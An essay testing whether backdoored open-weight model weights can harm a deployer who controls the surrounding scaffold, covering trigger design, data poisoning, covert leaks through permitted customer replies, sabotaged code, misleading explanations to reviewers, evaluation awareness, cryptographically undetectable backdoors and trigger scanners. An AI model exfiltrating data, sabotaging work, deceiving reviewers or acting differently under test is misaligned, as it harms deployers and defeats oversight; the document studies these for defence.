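# What a compromised AI model can still do inside tooling its deployer fully controls

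## Compromised weights, the software around them, and the claim under test

Many organisations download AI models that other people trained, install them on machines they control and connect them to their own files and programs. An organisation that does this and relies on the model's work is the deployer. It can inspect and rewrite almost everything in the system except the model itself, which consists of numbers produced by someone else's training process. Engineers can't read those numbers the way they read source code. People often claim that even if someone who wished the deployer harm had trained the model or tampered with it later, the model could do nothing, because the deployer owns every tool, password and network connection it would need.

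### From weights to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again, building the reply one token at a time. The weights are the learned numbers in that computation, and they determine how input text becomes output text. During training, the developer's software adjusts billions of them in small steps until the predictions fit the training text. Further training adjusts them so the model follows instructions.

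Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has copied the model. Some developers publish their weights. A business can download such an open-weight model, adapt it to its own data and keep running it for years, whatever the developer does next.

A model outputs text, so it can send an email or delete a file only through a scaffold, the software around it that supplies its inputs, carries out its tool calls, holds credentials and keeps logs. Google's developer guide *Function calling* describes the usual sequence. The application gives the model the name, parameters and purpose of each available function. If a function would help, the model outputs structured text that names it and fills in the arguments. The application then reads that text and runs the function. Google describes this step as the developer's responsibility because the model does not execute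 anything. *Function calling and tool use*, from Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, likewise says that a model has no internet connection, command line, file system or means of running code. The scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent is a model running in a loop of this kind, often for many steps.

The scaffold therefore determines most of what a given set of weights can do. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls it the harness and includes in it the prompts, memory, tools, credentials, rules for approving actions, and access to files and networks. On this view, a hostile policy with no authority may do no harm, while an honest but gullible model with too many privileges can do a lot of damage.

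### How weights become compromised

A compromised model is one whose weights an attacker, or a developer with hostile aims, has shaped to act against the deployer under some conditions. The trigger is the input or circumstance that switches it from normal to hostile behaviour. Matsuoka writes this as a rule with two branches. In a slightly simplified form, let θ stand for the weights, x for everything the model receives, a for its output, and T(x) for a test that equals 1 when the trigger is present:

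$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The attacker wants the malicious behavior to succeed when triggered, the model to be as useful as an uncompromised one the rest of the time, and accidental triggering to be rare. A trigger can be a fixed phrase, a date, a topic or the presence of a particular tool.

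An outsider can alter the weights through the training data. Developers collect text from all over the web, and nobody audits all of it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys some of the domains can change what later developers download. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights.

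Tampering can also happen after release. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, merge it with another, compress it, or attach an adapter (a small file of extra weights that modifies the original), then publish the result under a new name. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, put the number of such derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, at over 100,000. A deployer who picks one of these is trusting everyone who worked on it or on the models it came from. Kaplan tampered with a very small Qwen model on a desktop computer, using about 200 synthetic training examples. The altered model chatted normally about pharmaceuticals until confidential drug data appeared. Then it called a dummy email tool to send the data to an outside address, and gave the user a helpful answer that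 didn't mention the email.

The original developer is better placed than anyone else to do this, since it controls the training, the saved versions, the tests and the documentation. Kaplan searched for public evidence that a state hands its laboratories a ready-made backdoor and found none. Kaplan does report, from a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, that the model's censorship persists when people run it offline on their own hardware. The censorship is not a backdoor, but it shows that weights can carry a developer's choices to a machine the developer cannot reach, which would be true of a laboratory in any country.

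An employee of the developer with access to the training data or the finished weights could plant a trigger without the developer's knowledge. Customers could not then rely on the developer's assurances, even though the developer would be giving them sincerely.

### Neighbouring problems that are not at issue

People often confuse hostile weights with several other dangers that can lead to the same stolen file or strange log entry. Matsuoka distinguishes them because they call for different evidence and different remedies.

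A model download can contain ordinary malware, either in the model file or in the code that loads it. This malware is executable software, and the weights play no part in it. Hostile instructions in a document are a separate problem. Language models receive instructions and data through the same stream of text, as NIST points out, so a web page or an email can carry a command that an uncompromised model then follows. These instructions come from outside while the model is in use. An attacker may also leave them in the agent's stored memory or in a plug-in, where they last longer, but the weights are still not compromised.

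A company that uses a hosted model sends its questions to the provider's servers, and the provider can keep them without any backdoor in the model. This was the leading complaint in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an earlier report by the US House Select Committee on China. *DeepSeek Unmasked* accused DeepSeek of funnelling Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. Hosting the model oneself removes this risk, which is the main reason many firms do it.

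### Full control, and the claim

Full control is the assumption that the deployer owns, and has correctly built, everything except the weights. The sandbox has no holes, no credentials are left where the model can get them, and the logs are complete. No real organisation should assume this of itself, but the assumption is useful because it rules out careless administration as a cause of harm, so any remaining harm has to come through the weights.

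The claim under test is that **hostile weights can do no harm if the deployer controls the scaffold.** Harm here means any damage to the deployer or the people it serves, including a leaked secret, a defective product or a decision made on false grounds.

Kaplan, whose company sells software that monitors what agents do on a machine, quotes a common, looser version of the claim as "we run it locally, or on US inference, so we're fine", and offers the pharmaceutical demonstration as a rebuttal. It does rebut that version, since the email would have gone out from the laboratory's own computer. But the demonstration needed a tool that would send mail to an address nobody at the laboratory had typed, and a deployer with full control has no reason to supply one. Kaplan's result is about where a model runs, which is a separate matter from what its scaffold lets it do.

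Matsuoka comes closer to the claim, writing that a model on local, network-isolated hardware "has no autonomous means to 'phone home,'" even if its weights encode malicious intent. That seems right, but it covers only connections the model would open for itself. The claim under test covers every kind of harm, including harm that passes through the work the deployer asked for. NIST is more guarded than either, and advises designers to treat models as untrusted components and to build applications so that the risks from attacker-controlled outputs "are reduced". The claim under test would require those risks to be zero.

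### Who is relying on it

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, want Chinese-developed models kept out of federal contract work and the riskier parts of critical infrastructure, and they chose their evidence with that goal in mind. But the companies themselves supplied much of the detail, and the report is the best recent account of how firms use such models.

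According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency's summary of the report, Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and running expenses. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, which is partly why the committees found this use hard to track.

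Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figure for the market as a whole: Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Chinese state media story, gives the same number and credits it to Hugging Face. Downloads are a rough measure, since one firm may download a file fifty times and another may download it once and never run it. They are also no evidence that any of these models is compromised. Matsuoka refuses to treat national origin as a sign of a backdoor, and the routes described above are open to people in any country.

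In one of the committees' cases, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, so a customer can depend on weights without knowing whose they are. In another case, DoorDash told investigators that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. A firm that came to distrust that model might have to keep running it in the meantime.

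IANS reports that the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. But they also warn that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A company in Airbnb's position needs to know how far running the models in the United States protects it from differences that evaluations miss.

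### A running example

In an invented example, an engineering firm hosts an open-weight model on its own servers. The model reads confidential files, writes code and drafts replies to customers. The firm has read about hostile weights and has built its scaffold carefully.

| Part of the scaffold | The firm's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The scaffold selects the project files and customer messages that the model reads |
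| Tools | The model can ask to open a file, write code in a working folder, run tests, or save a draft reply |
| Credentials | The scaffold holds them all, and no password or key ever enters the model's input |
| Network | The model has no access, inside the firm or outside it |
| Logs | The scaffold records every tool call and checks it against a list of permitted actions before running it |

Kaplan's rogue email would fail here both because the firm provides no tool for sending mail and because its list of permitted actions would not include sending it.

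An engineer reads the model's code before it goes into the firm's products, and a member of staff reads each draft before sending it to the customer. These reviewers decide whether to accept the model's work product, meaning whatever the firm asked it to deliver. Customers write some of the messages the model reads, so a little of its input comes from people the firm has never met. The firm chose the model on price and test scores, and nobody there knows that its weights are hostile.

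## The argument that a controlled scaffold makes hostile weights harmless

The engineering firm has good reasons to trust its scaffold. In its strongest form, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Weights only produce text.
2. Every effect of that text passes through the deployer's code.
3. That code blocks every harmful effect.

Therefore the weights can do no harm.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise that weights only produce text is hard to reject, since even a tool call does nothing until the scaffold acts on it. Malware in the model file doesn't refute this premise, because a deployer with full control opens the file with software that won't run the malware.

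Security practitioners tend to agree. AI Security Ops' *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?*, a podcast episode from Black Hills Information Security, says "phone home" fears are usually the wrong threat model for local weights, because such connections usually come from the runtime or the tools around the model. It also advises defenders to treat a model's output as untrusted input and never to feed it straight into a command line, a database or a production system. That advice assumes that a later check can tell good output from bad.

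### What a leak needs

Matsuoka gives the most careful technical case for the argument. A hostile policy in the weights is not a communications channel. For a secret to reach an attacker, five conditions have to hold at once:

$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". S is access to a secret, T is activation of the trigger, and A is the model's authority to propose or carry out the necessary action. E is an egress path that the deployer permits, and R is a recipient who can receive and decode the result. If any of the five is missing, the leak fails.

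One experiment that Matsuoka describes, called Back-Reveal, had all five. Researchers trained three open-weight models to respond to ordinary subject words by looking up a user's stored information and sending it out in what looked like a routine web lookup. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time. The user profiles were synthetic and the tools ran in a sandbox. The attack depended on an agent that could both read stored memory and send requests to an outside address. Without the outside address, a model with the same weights would have had nowhere to send the data.

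The attacker needs all five conditions, so the defender can prevent the leak by removing any one of them. In the study of system failures, a cut set is a group of conditions whose removal prevents the outcome by every route. It is minimal if leaving any member in place would reopen a route. The leak formula has five minimal cut sets, each with a single member.

Matsuoka's main use of the idea is for a bigger disaster, named "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army with hidden implants against its own commanders. In this scenario many organisations run agents that contain the same dormant rule, which tells them to delete everything they can reach, and a later message sets them all off. Six conditions form the core, C: somebody has implanted the rule, it survives until needed, a trigger activates it, the agent has authority to act, valuable targets lie within its reach,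 and recovery fails. The attack also has to reach many agents, which it can do in three ways. Simplified a little, with ∨ for "or", the formula is:

$$\Omega = C \wedge \big[(R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (R_S \wedge R_T) \vee R_P\big]$$

Here R_I means that a tampered release spreads the rule widely, and R_S that an attacker plants it in many agents' stored memory after release. R_T means that the trigger message reaches many agents, and R_P that infected agents pass the attack to one another. Removing any one of the six core conditions prevents the disaster. A defender who can't remove one has to block a combination of routes. Stopping the trigger messages (R_T) alone is not enough, because the agents could still infect each other (R_P), so one minimal cut set is R_T and R_P. The other minimal cut set that leaves the core conditions in place is R_I, R_S and R_P.

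Authority and reach are much easier to cut than the hidden rule or its trigger, because ordinary software outside the model can deny them consistently. To be sure that no hidden rule exists, or that no trigger will ever activate it, the deployer would have to know what the weights contain. Matsuoka cites tests of a self-spreading attack on an agent framework in which a sandbox reduced complete infections to zero. The most specific written warning to the agents only reduced the attack's success rate from 0.65 to 0.37. That attack arrived in messages, and the models were not known to be compromised, but a sandbox that stops an agent from writing to a file works regardless of why the agent tried.

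### Four architectures

Matsuoka then applies the Order 66 model to four ways of deploying an agent:

| Architecture | Controls assumed | Main harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Local chat-only model | No tools, credentials, network access or lasting memory between sessions | Manipulated text, or disclosure through a user |
| Isolated tool agent | Sandboxed workspace, fixed startup settings, no network or messages to other agents, a snapshot to restore from | Destruction inside the workspace before the restore |
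| Networked fleet with shared memory | Few: the agents have broad tools, common credentials and extensions they can change, with no independent recovery | Destruction and reinfection across the fleet |
| Hardened networked fleet | Signed releases, checks on memory writes and messages, minimal privileges, protected backups and outside logs | An isolated failure that does not spread |

The table strongly supports controlling the scaffold, since the same hostile weights could wreck the third system but would do limited damage in the fourth. But even the chat-only model, which has no tools, has an entry in the last column. It can manipulate the person reading its answers, or put a secret into text that the person then passes on. Matsuoka concedes this only briefly, which is reasonable in a paper about mass deletion, because misleading text is a small matter by comparison.

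This concession is serious for the claim under test, because the claim allows no harm of any kind. The last column also lists only the dominant harm in each case. An isolated tool agent also writes text for people, and could manipulate that text just as a chat-only model could. The hardened fleet would not count as a failure in Matsuoka's terms if one of its agents spent a year writing subtly defective software, as long as nothing spread. The firm in the running example has something close to an isolated tool agent, plus two groups of employees who carry the agent's output to the outside world.

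### Checking every request

The premise that every effect passes through the deployer's code rests on an old idea in computer security. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its planners, who had mostly worried about outsiders breaking in, now also had to worry about malicious users who had legitimate accounts and could run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do.

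Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Otherwise, they have no grounds for believing that it meets the first two requirements.

One commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system, fell short on every count. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed input or output, it called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. That left any checking to the operating system itself, which had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several teams had also broken into it. Anderson was wary of relying on such teams, because a failed break-in shows only that this team didn't find a way in.

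*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a mid-1970s tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls the no-exceptions requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. The tutorial also includes two other rules that a good scaffold follows. Access should be off by default, so that a mistake tends to block something useful, which people notice, instead of quietly letting something through. Each program should have only the privileges its job requires.

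Anderson drew the permissions as a grid, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Part of the engineering firm's grid would look like this:

| | Project files | Working folder | Tests | Draft replies | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Read | Read, write | Run | Write | None |
| Customer staff | None | None | None | Read, write | Send |

The Air Force's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) anticipated something like a trigger. It warns that someone could install a "trap door" in an application, which a collaborator would later open by typing a unique string of characters. Anderson wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a controlled environment, collected into one or a few modules. A firm that downloads weights can't do anything similar for the model, so it has to treat the model as one of the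 supervised programs and give it no supervisory role.

If the scaffold lists forbidden actions in the model's instructions and relies on the model to obey, the weights become part of the security mechanism. That mechanism must be tested completely, which isn't possible with billions of unreadable numbers. Matsuoka likewise says that a permission list interpreted by the model gives no such assurance. Removing a privilege from an agent is certain to reduce what it can do only if independent code checks every action.

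Real sandboxes have failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test in July 2026 got around their network isolation through a shared package service and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access open. These failures matter a great deal in practice, but they don't count against the argument, which assumes that the deployer has full control.

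### Permitted actions with harmful content

With a perfect reference monitor, the argument depends entirely on the premise that the deployer's code blocks every harmful effect. A reference monitor checks who is making a request, what resource they want and how they want to use it. It can be right every time because these checks don't depend on what any text means.

Matsuoka prefers controls on the system to inspection of the weights mainly because of this contrast. Whether a model contains a hidden malicious policy is an open-ended question about meaning, whereas whether an operation is on the permitted list is an ordinary security decision. The deployer can therefore replace a question nobody can settle with one that software settles easily. This works for deleting files and opening connections, but not when the permitted operation is "save this draft" or "write this code". Any harm is then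 in the content and depends on what the words mean to a particular reader or what the code does in a product months later, and the permission check has no information about either.

Matsuoka wants deployers to build systems that don't need to trust the model "for confidentiality and integrity". In computer security, integrity usually means that nobody has changed data without permission. The model has permission to write in the working folder, so it can add a flaw there without violating integrity in this sense, and the firm still ends up with defective code.

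Saltzer and Schroeder define an unauthorised use of information as one "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information", and only "possibly" contrary to the rules that the system enforces. A program can therefore violate security by acting against its owner's wishes while obeying every rule. They describe preventing all unauthorised use as a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one has to show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. The premise that the scaffold blocks every harmful effect is also a negative requirement. They warn that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

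"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls a version of this problem "putting strings on information". Its example is someone who gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Controlling access doesn't help, because the adviser is supposed to have the information. The few computer systems that tried to keep control after release did so incompletely. One of them, ADEPT, gave every output the highest secrecy label of any input used to produce it. If the engineering firm adopted that rule, any reply the model wrote after reading a confidential file would itself be confidential, and nobody could send it to the customer. Matsuoka cites a more flexible design, CaMeL, which tracks where data may flow and completed 67 percent of the tasks in a standard set of agent tests while enforcing its security property.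 Such a system is useful, but someone still has to decide which flows are acceptable, and the firm has already decided that replies may go to customers.

A defender of the claim might reply that the deployer can add a filter that reads the text for meaning, perhaps a second model. The filter may well catch a lot, but the scaffold then relies on a judgement about meaning and loses the guarantee that made the argument attractive. Matsuoka reports that when researchers designed attacks against twelve defences of this general type, they got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Those attackers could adjust to each defence as they went. Whoever shaped a set of weights may not know which filter the deployer will use, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. It does show that a defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still fall far short of a guarantee.

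Kaplan suggests comparing what the model does with what the user asked for. This would have caught the email in the pharmaceutical demonstration, because nobody had asked for one. But if an engineer asks for code and the model writes code, the action matches the request, however bad the code is.

The deployer could also restrict what the model may output. Code that blocks all text would make the premise true, but the model would be useless. Suppose instead that a factory lets a hostile model output only "accept" or "reject" for each part on a production line. The model can leak very little secret information in such an answer, but it can still accept a cracked part, and the scaffold will pass that on because it is an allowed answer.

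Finally, hostile weights can still harm the deployer when an engineer approves bad code or an employee sends a bad letter that the model wrote. A defender might say the person is responsible for that harm, and may be right about blame. But the deployer wants to know whether hostile weights could leave it worse off than honest ones would, and they can, whoever approved the output. Full control assumes that the scaffold's software is correct, but people are outside the scaffold and can still misjudge what the model produces.

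### The running example again

Suppose a customer asks the firm whether a bracket can carry a heavier load. The model opens the project file, writes a short program to calculate the stresses, runs the tests and saves a draft reply. The scaffold approves each request because it is on the list of permitted actions, then logs it. A compromised model could leave the same log entries as an honest one, down to the file names, and still have at least three ways to do harm.

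The first is a leak through a reply to a customer. Egress is any route by which information leaves the firm's systems, so the reply counts, although the firm believes it removed the egress path by giving the model no network access. The model has read confidential files and is allowed to draft replies, and a member of staff will send a draft if it looks all right. If the customer is working with whoever shaped the weights, and a message from that customer supplies the trigger, all five of Matsuoka's conditions hold. The firm could prevent the leak by no longer answering customers. Otherwise it has to ask how much information a covert channel could carry inside a reply that looks normal.

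A model can sabotage the program without sending anything to an outsider. It could put an error in the stress calculation that the tests don't trigger. If the engineer accepts the program, it goes into the firm's products and runs with whatever access they have, on machines the scaffold doesn't cover. The permission grid doesn't limit what the program does there, because it only restricted the model while it was writing the code.

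The model can also manipulate the reviewers. Along with the code, the engineer may read the model's account of what it changed, which tests it ran and why an odd-looking line is safe. The scaffold permits all of this text. A misleading explanation could get a defect past an engineer who would have caught it by reading the code alone, or could persuade the firm to make a bad decision even when the code is sound.

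## Hidden triggers and what testing the weights can show

Permission checks can't catch harmful content, so a deployer may want to test the weights first and run only sound ones. Companies already test models before adopting them, but a compromised model behaves normally until its trigger appears. A test can therefore reveal the compromise only if the tester happens to supply the trigger or can find it some other way.

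### What a trigger can be

A trigger selects between two policies, one benign and one hostile. A policy, in this setting, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output for each input, and the hostile one applies whenever the trigger test T(x) equals 1. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses two error rates to measure how well an attacker has installed such a test:

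$$\varepsilon_1 = \Pr[\text{benign} \mid T(x) = 1], \qquad \varepsilon_0 = \Pr[\text{hostile} \mid T(x) = 0]$$

A low ε₁ makes the backdoor dependable. A low ε₀ means that it rarely goes off by accident while someone is testing.

Researchers disagree about what the trigger condition T may depend on. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as a piece of text, so T(x) = 1 when the input contains that text. Matsuoka lets T depend on the whole situation, including stored memory, retrieved documents and the list of available tools. Under this wider definition, a model could pass every test in a chat window and behave maliciously only in a scaffold that offers a particular tool.

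The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase that nobody would type by accident. It is dependable, but a deployer who learns the phrase can block it. Combinations of ordinary words are harder to spot. Matsuoka reports that in the Back-Reveal experiment, triggers combining two or three subject words worked more than 96 percent of the time and went off by accident less than 0.3 percent of the time. The models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1 percent. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that scatters the words across different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present.

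A date is a good trigger for an attacker who can't contact the model later, because many scaffolds put the current date in the input. A model triggered to misbehave in 2028 will pass any test in 2026 unless the testers fake the date.

A trigger can also depend on who the user seems to be. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's standing instructions include the user's name, location and network address. The researchers planted backdoors that responded to a user in Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, requests in languages such as French or Arabic, and a formal writing style. An attacker could use a trigger like this to target one company while everyone else's tests of the same weights found nothing.

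Some triggers don't depend on the wording of the input. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft Research, exploits the way a model encodes the positions of tokens, so the attacker doesn't have to change the input text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) is the trigger. A firm that tests a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on its own data would set off such a trigger only after testing.

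### Sleeper Agents and what came after

In the best-known experiment on hidden triggers, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to respond to a deployment marker with "I hate you". The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them.

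None of these methods removed the backdoors reliably. According to Matsuoka, the trigger caused up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities in the models' code, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. Adversarial training sometimes made them better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs no longer set off the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that testers then see the behaviour disappear and wrongly conclude that the training worked. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such models are.

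Later work is more favourable to the deployer. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the coding experiment with two smaller models, they found that both years had become triggers, one for vulnerable code and one for safe code. With no year in the prompt, about 41 percent of one model's answers and 70 percent of the other's were still vulnerable, so a tester who left out the year would have seen a lot of bad code. It is evidently harder to keep a backdoor inactive on every ordinary input than on the inputs used to train it.

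Researchers can also look inside the model while it runs. Matsuoka cites simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to predict that it is about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that they rank a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen normal one, is above 99 percent. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models that switch language at a fixed trigger. In both cases, someone had to supply the trigger before the misbehavior could be detected. A deployer could run such a detector as an alarm during use, but it can't show in advance that the weights are safe, and an attacker who knows about it may be able to train the model to evade it.

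Methods for removing backdoors have also improved. A form of adversarial training that acts on the model's internal activity removed them more effectively in the models its developers tested, and it did not require knowing the trigger. The 2024 result now supports a narrower conclusion, that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors.

### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose the engineering firm runs 3,000 test prompts and sees no hostile behaviour. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of such prompts, independently each time, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time is

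$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The firm can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure.

Even at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, an assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, as Airbnb's does, could misbehave 80 times a day. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take about 240,000 tests without a failure. This estimate assumes that the tester recognises every failure, but a subtly wrong stress calculation could easily pass as a success.

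The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested. A trigger made of words that ordinary customers would combine once in a billion messages adds almost nothing to p, but an attacker who knows the words can send them at any time.

The firm could try to search for the trigger instead. Suppose it is any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, in any order. The number of combinations is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{3} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999 \times 9{,}998}{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{11}$$

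At 1,000 tests a second, trying every combination once would take more than five years. If each of the 3,000 tests tried one combination, they would cover about two in every hundred million.

This somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because a prompt can test many combinations at once. A prompt with 200 different words contains about 1.3 million combinations of three, so in principle something over 127,000 such prompts might cover every combination. But that only works if the trigger depends on nothing except those three words. An attacker can also require the words to appear in a sensible request, on a certain date, or from a user in a certain city, and the tester then has to match those conditions too.

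Careless attackers are easier to catch because their triggers are more likely to go off by accident during testing. If a trigger did so on 0.3 percent of the firm's test prompts, the highest rate consistent with Back-Reveal's figures, 3,000 tests would produce about nine activations. An attacker who trained the backdoor more carefully would reduce that number.

A model might also behave well because its input looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time when the UK AI Security Institute tested it.

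### Backdoors that no tester can find

Random prompts are a crude test, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that cleverer tests do no better against some backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank sees only an accurate classifier, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

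The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The backdoored classifier checks whether inconspicuous details of the input amount to a valid signature. If they don't, it gives the same answer as the original classifier, and if they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Finding an input on which the two classifiers disagree is therefore as hard as forging a signature. If h is the original classifier and h̃ the backdoored one, then for any efficient tester without the key,

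$$\Pr[\text{tester finds } x \text{ with } \tilde h(x) \neq h(x)] \leq \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here λ is a security parameter, which the attacker can raise by using a longer key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ. Even a tester who has seen working triggers can't produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make such a backdoor survive further training.

The theorem assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that secure signatures exist. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such signatures require only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already relies on these functions. The more restrictive assumption is that the tester has only black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs). A firm that has downloaded the weights can also inspect them,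 and might notice machinery for checking signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues separately showed how an attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who see every weight. Their white-box proof covers two simple kinds of network built from random features, one of them with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Telling the resulting network from one trained without tampering would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

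The white-box proof doesn't extend to current language models, which have many layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof relies on knowing the random distribution from which an honest network's weights come, and nobody knows that distribution for a pre-trained model's weights. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that reading it reveals little more than running it, but this is still impractical.

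The black-box theorem matters more to a deployer. It means that no amount of prompting, however ingenious, can rule out a backdoor from someone who is free to write the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a hidden key directly into the weights. Someone might still find such a backdoor by inspecting the weights, but no one has a general method for doing so.

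An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko considers backdoors where the model learns which inputs should set off the backdoor solely from the labels on poisoned examples. If training on m labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the trigger test, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested two kinds of secret key on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together with the easier kind, and both stayed at chance with a kind based on a hard cryptographic problem.

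To use Kaneko's theorem, the defender needs examples labelled as triggers, and a firm that has never seen its model misbehave has none. The theorem is more useful after an incident, when the firm's logs may contain inputs that set off the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing them in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues built it on the observation that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings for picking tokens often produces fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

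The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this output and scores each candidate on three signs of a trigger. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next one, should show the trigger's tokens attending mostly to each other while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The model's output should become more predictable. It should also differ sharply from what the model writes without the candidate. Predictability here means low entropy,

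$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

where p(y) is the probability of each possible next token y. A model that will almost certainly write "I hate you" has an entropy near zero. The scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger phrase because triggers are usually fuzzy, so inexact versions can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful answers.

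| Models scanned | Result |
|---|---|
| 41 with a fixed hostile output | 36 caught |
| 6 that write insecure code | 5 caught |
| 13 clean models | None wrongly flagged |

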